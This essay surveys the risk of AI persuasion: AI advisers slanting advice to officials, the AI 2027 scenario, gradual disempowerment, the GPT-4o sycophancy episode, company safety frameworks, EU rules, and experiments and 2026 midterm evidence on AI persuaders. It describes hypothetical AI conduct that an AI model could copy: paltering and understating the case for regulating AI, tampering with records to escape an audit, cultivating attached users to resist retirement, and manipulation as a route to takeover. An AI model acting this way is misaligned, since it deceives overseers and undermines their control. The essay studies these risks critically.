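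A human adviser reaches only a few people, and the leader can ask someone else. But one AI model could advise a minister, the minister's staff and the opposition at the same time. It could also summarise the reports they read and choose which letters they see. A minister who doubted its advice on AI regulation might ask it for the opposing case and get a weak version. If the minister then turned to a civil servant who had consulted the same model, the civil servant's agreement with it would look like independent confirmation.

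This reply is convincing about reach, but an AI controls the checks on its advice only if no independent source remains. Competing companies' models might expose one another. In the sequel to *AI 2027*, a rival company's model examines Agent-4 and concludes that it is misaligned. But Agent-4 has already tampered with its records and points to its examiner's own suspicious behaviour, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. The White House shuts Agent-4 down anyway because it judges Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned. A rival adviser can therefore help even without conclusive evidence if somebody is willing to act on a probability, but it would not help if the two AIs colluded.

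Some sceptics also object to calling this persuasion. If officials defer to an AI because it is usually right and they cannot keep up, making it less eloquent would barely help. They would need a way to know whether its advice was honest.

### Losing control without a persuader

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control even if no AI ever sought power. They say economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent.

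If AI could do almost all work better and more cheaply, most income would no longer go to workers, who would then have less to spend. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to those that did not. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would need its citizens less and have less reason to represent them. These changes would reinforce one another, since companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation. People might stay rich for a while but still lose influence over what the economy produced. In the worst case, they would become unable to afford land, energy or food.

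Persuasion has only a supporting role in this scenario, and ordinary companies and governments do much of the persuading. An honest AI adviser could make things worse by correctly telling each company that it would lose money if it kept humans in charge. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each AI follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

The argument seems weakest about the early stages, when voters could still tax or restrict AI and would have an obvious reason to do so. Kulveit and colleagues reply that anyone who resists will lose out to those who do not, but governments have often restrained profitable industries. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, also points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while humans steadily lose power. A society in that much trouble might not keep improving AI at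 the same pace.

### Attachment and flattery

An AI might also gain influence because people grow fond of it, as Harari warned in 2023. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this signal weakened others that had kept sycophancy in check. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and so many users protested that it restored the old model for paying customers within days.

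GPT-4o's users got OpenAI to reverse a decision to retire the model, though there is no sign that GPT-4o planned this. A misaligned AI that wanted to keep running would benefit from supporters like these. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay posted online, argues that an AI could win over many such people, help the most promising into positions of power and drop the rest. It suggests the heads of AI companies as the first targets. The writer's opponent in the debate that prompted the essay thought society would adapt, as it does to other new tricks. One commenter reported that people who declared their love for a chatbot were mostly older and about four-fifths women, while young engineers and security experts, whose help would be more useful to an AI, seemed resistant. This is only one person's impression, but it raises a fair question about whether the people an AI would most need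 would become attached to it.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than humans did. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, sycophantic answers made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more eager to use it again.

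Companies therefore have a commercial reason to build flattering models. But flattery tends to confirm what people already think, so it is a poor way to change their minds. It would be most dangerous when the listener already wanted the outcome the AI was pursuing. An official who hoped to hear that a powerful system was safe would be easy to persuade, much like the Oversight Committee.

### What companies and regulators guard against

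OpenAI once treated persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published two months after Altman's forecast of superhuman persuasion, listed persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy. A model was rated Medium if its output was about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, High if it matched a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI promised not to release a model still rated High after safeguards, and to stop developing one still rated Critical.

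In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risk categories it closely tracks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits close tracking to dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet the criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. It added that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI said it would instead rely on its rules against political manipulation, campaigning and lobbying, on investigations of misuse, and on work towards labelling AI-generated content.

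In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society had to respond too, but denied that this excused OpenAI. He also reported output from OpenAI's own model o3 that called the company's argument unconvincing and recommended restoring persuasion, at least as a research topic. OpenAI's reasoning makes more sense for propaganda than for AI advisers, because labeling text as machine-written doesn't protect an official who chose to use a chatbot.

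OpenAI again included harmful manipulation as a risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no levels for it, although it does for the other three risks. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Its levels for loss of control cover models that deceive people or evade monitoring.

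Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety rules. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in ways likely to add to severe harm. Google classes this as misuse, meaning that a person uses the model to manipulate others. It recommends only moderate security because it expects the harm to come slowly and thinks society could defend itself. That is less reassuring in a scenario like *AI 2027*, where slow progress keeps people from noticing the danger. A separate threshold covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out their significantly undermining human control.

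Google DeepMind (2026) also described how it tests for manipulation. Researchers record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to an AI explicitly steered to manipulate, an AI without that steering, or a comparison group without AI. Afterwards they measure attitudes and behaviour. They assess how prone the model is to manipulate as well as whether it succeeds. Measuring this propensity is useful because a model that manipulates without instructions is closer to a misaligned one.

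Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be either the aim or the effect, so regulators need not prove that anyone intended it. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, adds a duty to assess the risk in advance. It lists harmful manipulation among four major risks and specifically mentions the targeting of high-stakes decision-makers. OpenAI's description of the risk mentions elections, public opinion and democratic processes, but not decision-makers.

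Suppose ministers rely on an AI that never lies but regularly understates the case for restricting AI. This is paltering again, so fact-checking would miss it. To detect it, someone would have to compare the AI's advice across many questions, including ones in which it had no stake.

| Safeguard | What it covers | Would it catch this adviser? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's persuasion category, 2023–2025 | Very persuasive messages and conversations | Probably not, since a trusted adviser could succeed at the Medium level |
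| OpenAI's rules since April 2025 | Deception and sabotage of safeguards, as a research topic | Only if tests exposed the deception |
| OpenAI's document for regulators | Influence campaigns and evasion of monitoring | Possibly, if monitoring compared advice across users |
| Google's manipulation threshold | Misuse of a model that can greatly change beliefs and behaviour | It might reveal the ability, but not the slant |
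| Google's stealth threshold | Models that could evade oversight | Perhaps, if reviewers examined the advice itself |
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Manipulative techniques that cause significant harm | Only if someone could prove the technique and the harm |
| EU code of practice | Manipulation of the public or of key decision-makers | In principle, but companies have barely developed the tests |

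Some of these safeguards also don't fully cover the first steps in *AI 2027*, where Agent-5 wins over its own developers before any public release, and then officials and generals. Google requires safeguards against manipulation only for models it releases externally, though its reviews of stealthy models include risky internal uses. OpenAI's document for regulators covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

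## AI beats expert persuaders but elections barely move, December 2025 to December 2026

In mid-2025 researchers still disagreed about whether conversation made AI more persuasive on political issues. A far larger study, published in *Science* that December, found that it did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the study with several universities. According to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, more than 76,000 people took part, and 19 language models argued for 707 political positions. The researchers compared people's opinions afterwards with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

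According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, the conversations moved opinion by about 10 points on average, and by 41 to 52 per cent more than a single written message did. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point, and the instructions given to the model mattered more. A model told to concentrate on facts and evidence was 27 per cent more persuasive than one told simply to persuade. No other strategy did as well, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values.

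Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a mass of text, made a bigger difference. When the researchers trained a small, freely available model on examples of successful persuasion, it matched or beat much larger commercial ones. Two versions of one leading model, equal in size and released seven months apart, differed more in persuasiveness than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A campaign or a government could therefore get a very persuasive model without building a very large one, so the earlier finding that size brings diminishing returns offers limited reassurance.

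The changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. AISI suggests that a model pressed for many facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material. It does not conclude that false claims are more convincing than true ones.

### Voters and campaign advertisements

In the same week Nature published a study by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues in which chatbots argued for a leading candidate before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The chatbots changed people's preferences, again relying mainly on evidence and politeness. The American shift was small, as the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford notes in *Language models are persuasive*, but most people had long since picked a side in the 2024 Trump–Harris race. The effects were still larger than those of typical political advertisements, though that comparison is shaky because the advertising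 figures came from earlier experiments on other people.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) directly compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. Joshua Kalla had co-written the work that found that campaign contact had no average effect on votes. In August 2025 the researchers randomly assigned Americans to talk with one of four chatbots, watch a 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement, or watch an unrelated video. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state residents pay, and the advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. The advertisement on that issue failed to play, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points by adjusting a result from an earlier study.

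Even the advertisement did far better here than advertisements do in presidential races, probably because few people have a firm view on tuition rules. The chatbots also had more time with their audience, with a typical conversation running to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, so the experiment compares conversation with advertising more than it compares levels of skill. Telling the chatbots to concentrate on information had worked very well in the Science study, but here it brought no overall gain and made GPT-4.1 markedly less persuasive.

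### AI against debaters and canvassers

To test whether AI was more persuasive than skilled people, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave both the same task in four experiments with 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human.

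Some of the human persuaders were ordinary members of the public, and others had come through a four-round persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people. The 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held around 10,000 such conversations.

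| Persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human did reliably better than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders.

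Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their one-point gain in persuasiveness was not statistically significant. After coaching, they trailed the AI in their own experiment by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 before. The table shows a smaller pre-coaching gap of 4.6 points because it averages the AI's results over three experiments.

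The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and speed, and it then did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 92 seconds, while the AI without those limits produced 294 words in under a second. The chat program widened the speed gap because people could not paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied. A canvasser with a file of ready answers might do better, but there would also be no reason to slow the AI down outside the laboratory.

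Speed and length seem to matter because they let the AI say more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across the groups of humans and AIs, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. The researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own, so they cannot say why it matters. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

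### A pound for charity, and ten months later

Most persuasion experiments measure only opinions. In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. The AI competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers.

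Participants gave up something of their own, but this only slightly weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that people in these experiments lose nothing by changing their minds. Someone who gives up 21 pence in a survey might not give up £20 a month, let alone risk a career.

The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their views again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Among people from the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. The AI's remaining 1.9 points are still notable for a single quarter-hour chat, and they make it unlikely that participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted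 to hear. But a campaign that talked to voters in the spring would have little of the effect left by the autumn.

### Did people's defences work?

Stafford regards the two December 2025 studies as good news about human reason. If models persuade more by citing evidence than by using tricks from the psychological literature, he argues, then there are no magic words, and AI changes minds the way any decent argument does. He compares chatbots to books, which people have been able to fill with lies for centuries without being able to convince readers of whatever they like. He expects people to stop trusting models that turn out to be unreliable.

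The later experiments fit poorly with the last part of this. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the persuaders' claims and found that the share of false ones had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were about as persuasive as true ones and left people feeling that they had learned just as much. At full speed the AI made a claim roughly every 23 seconds, too fast for anyone to check. Participants did not notice the errors by themselves, though trust might still decline over months as journalists and rivals exposed them.

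Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, argues that chatbots get past epistemic vigilance, the mental checks on which Mercier's case for human stubbornness depends. On this account, people look for reasons to doubt what they hear, such as hesitation or an obvious motive, and provisionally accept it if they find none. A chatbot is fluent and attentive and has no visible stake in the outcome. In a person, those qualities usually take knowledge or effort, so a listener can infer something from them, but a chatbot has them whether or not it is right. Maynard calls them "honest non-signals" because the chatbot really is fluent and helpful, but the listener can infer nothing from that. He accepts that people learn much of their vigilance, as they learned to discount advertising, and might learn to discount these qualities in chatbots too.

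However, polish and apparent neutrality do not explain the AI's lead over the debaters, because participants did not know which partner was a machine, and the slowed-down AI lost its advantage though it was presumably just as fluent. Maynard also speculates that sophisticated people may be more vulnerable, but the AI's lead was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue. His idea works better when applied to the quantity of facts. A person who can instantly produce a dozen relevant facts has probably studied the subject, but an AI can do the same for either side of any question. Stafford is right that people were responding to the content, but they were poor at judging whether it was true.

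### The 2026 midterms

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli looked for evidence that AI persuasion had affected elections and found none. He reports that American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that spending, and they lost badly. If the advertisements had worked, he argues, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He adds that covert foreign campaigns using ChatGPT have attracted almost no real audience.

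The spending figure is accurate. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) had already counted $137 million by mid-October, and Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives the later total, which is more than 3,000 times that of 2024. However, Tadepalli applies Deck's 90 per cent to the money, when it refers to the number of advertisements. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put spending on all advertising for the election at more than $7 billion, so AI-generated advertisements made up less than 3 per cent of the total.

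More importantly, an AI-generated advertisement, like any other, cannot answer a question or make 37 claims in reply to a voter's doubts, and the experiments give no reason to expect much from it. It may even put people off. According to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, a study by political consultants found that voters distrusted a video significantly more when it carried an AI disclaimer.

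The polls are even weaker evidence. Voters won over by an advertisement by mid-October would already have told pollsters, so only very late persuasion could appear as a polling error. Polls also go wrong for other reasons. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, found that Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points, compared with a typical error of 2.8 points in either direction since 1998. He blames most of the error on pollsters' assumptions about who would turn out. In his own surveys, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14. Kellner (2026), in *Where America’s pollsters got the mid-terms wrong*, attributes about half of the error to young voters' sharp move to the left.

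Ordinary advertising is another possible cause of the polling errors. In late October, 93 per cent of the advertising money in Georgia's Senate race and 84 per cent in North Carolina's favoured Democrats, and these were two of the states where the polls underestimated Democrats most. But the polls were about as wrong in Texas, where two-thirds of the money favoured Republicans. The results rule out a large AI effect, but with errors this large and so many possible causes, nobody could detect an effect of half a point in either direction.

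### What a campaign chatbot could achieve

Some campaigns tried text-message chatbots, which are a closer match to the experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who dislikes AI but used it to text voters as another way to make them feel heard. Such chatbots can hold thousands of conversations in a day, far more than a campaign's staff and volunteers could. Democrats used at least some of these chatbots, so Tadepalli's assumption that AI messages mostly helped Republicans may not apply to them.

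The difficulty was getting voters to answer. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7 per cent of targeted voters replied. A group supporting a candidate in a Wisconsin judicial election told Wisconsin Public Radio that its AI assistant had texted more than 1.1 million people and that over 10,000 had responded, or about 0.9 per cent. A supplier quoted in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* claimed that 5 to 10 per cent of people reply, but he also said that his firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts.

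If the 1.7 per cent of targeted voters who reply each shift by the full 12.9 points found in the laboratory, and nobody else moves, the average shift across everyone targeted is 0.017 × 12.9, or about 0.22 points. If the effect decays as it did in the experiments, the average shift months later is 0.017 × 1.9, or about 0.03 points.

Most of these assumptions exaggerate the chatbot's effect. The calculation counts everyone who replies as having a full conversation, although the supplier says only 10 to 20 per cent of repliers exchange ten or more texts. It also assumes that policy views and votes are equally easy to change, and it leaves out the other side's messages. On the other hand, it covers only one conversation per voter and ignores anything that repliers pass on to friends. To move the whole targeted group by one point on the day, a campaign would need about 8 per cent of the group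 to have the full conversation. To make that shift last for months, it would need more than half.

### Whose attention does an AI need?

Simon, who had argued with Mercier in 2023 that fears about AI misinformation were overblown, now accepts that AI is persuasive in experiments, but he calls this the easy part. Anyone using a persuasive AI must first get people's attention and then change views they already hold. He also considers the savings modest once the cost of reaching people is included, citing an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with AI, against $100 with traditional methods. Hackenburg and colleagues largely agree, and say that how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

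The midterm evidence supports Simon on mass persuasion. It has much less bearing on an AI that needs to influence a few people who already consult it every day, as in *AI 2027*. That AI already has their attention, and it doesn't need to change their minds for long. While a voter persuaded by a chatbot in March must still agree in November, an official approving an AI system's access to a military network only has to agree when making the decision, which may be hard to reverse.

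In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, written for Forethought, an organisation that researches the transition to advanced AI, Linch (2026) argues that such persuasion is cause for alarm. Linch counts an AI as superhuman if it is meaningfully better than the best people on several important dimensions, for example if it clearly surpasses Bill Clinton at politics and Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. The definition covers deception, building relationships over time, and changing what people expect others to do, and it doesn't require hypnosis or irresistible arguments. An AI could help a coup, for instance, by convincing each general that the others already supported it.

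AI does not yet meet that standard. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (October 2026), Linch placed AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between an ordinary person's and a typical professional's, giving more weight to its limited impact on the world than to the experiments. Linch also observes that people in persuasion-heavy jobs have adopted AI at about the same rate as other office workers. Software engineers adopted it much faster, and salespeople would probably have done the same if AI were already better than they are at much of their work.

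Linch nevertheless thinks that AI could soon surpass the best humans at persuasion, and that manipulation is a key ability in many of the earliest and most likely routes to a takeover. Experiments may understate what models can do, partly because ethics rules stop researchers from letting them lie freely. AISI has also reported that a model resorted to social engineering without being asked, trying to manipulate people to get what it needed.

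The case that superhuman persuasion is near rests on forecasts, and nobody has shown that skill in a 14-minute chat carries over to diplomacy or to a working relationship of several years. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were strangers to their persuaders and had only a pound at stake. The researchers say that further tests are needed to learn whether repeated conversations would keep the effect from fading or make people more wary. New evidence that AI was speeding up AI research has led Linch to think it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI can do that research without people. The reverse order would be closer to Bostrom's old scenario, in which skill at research can come first.
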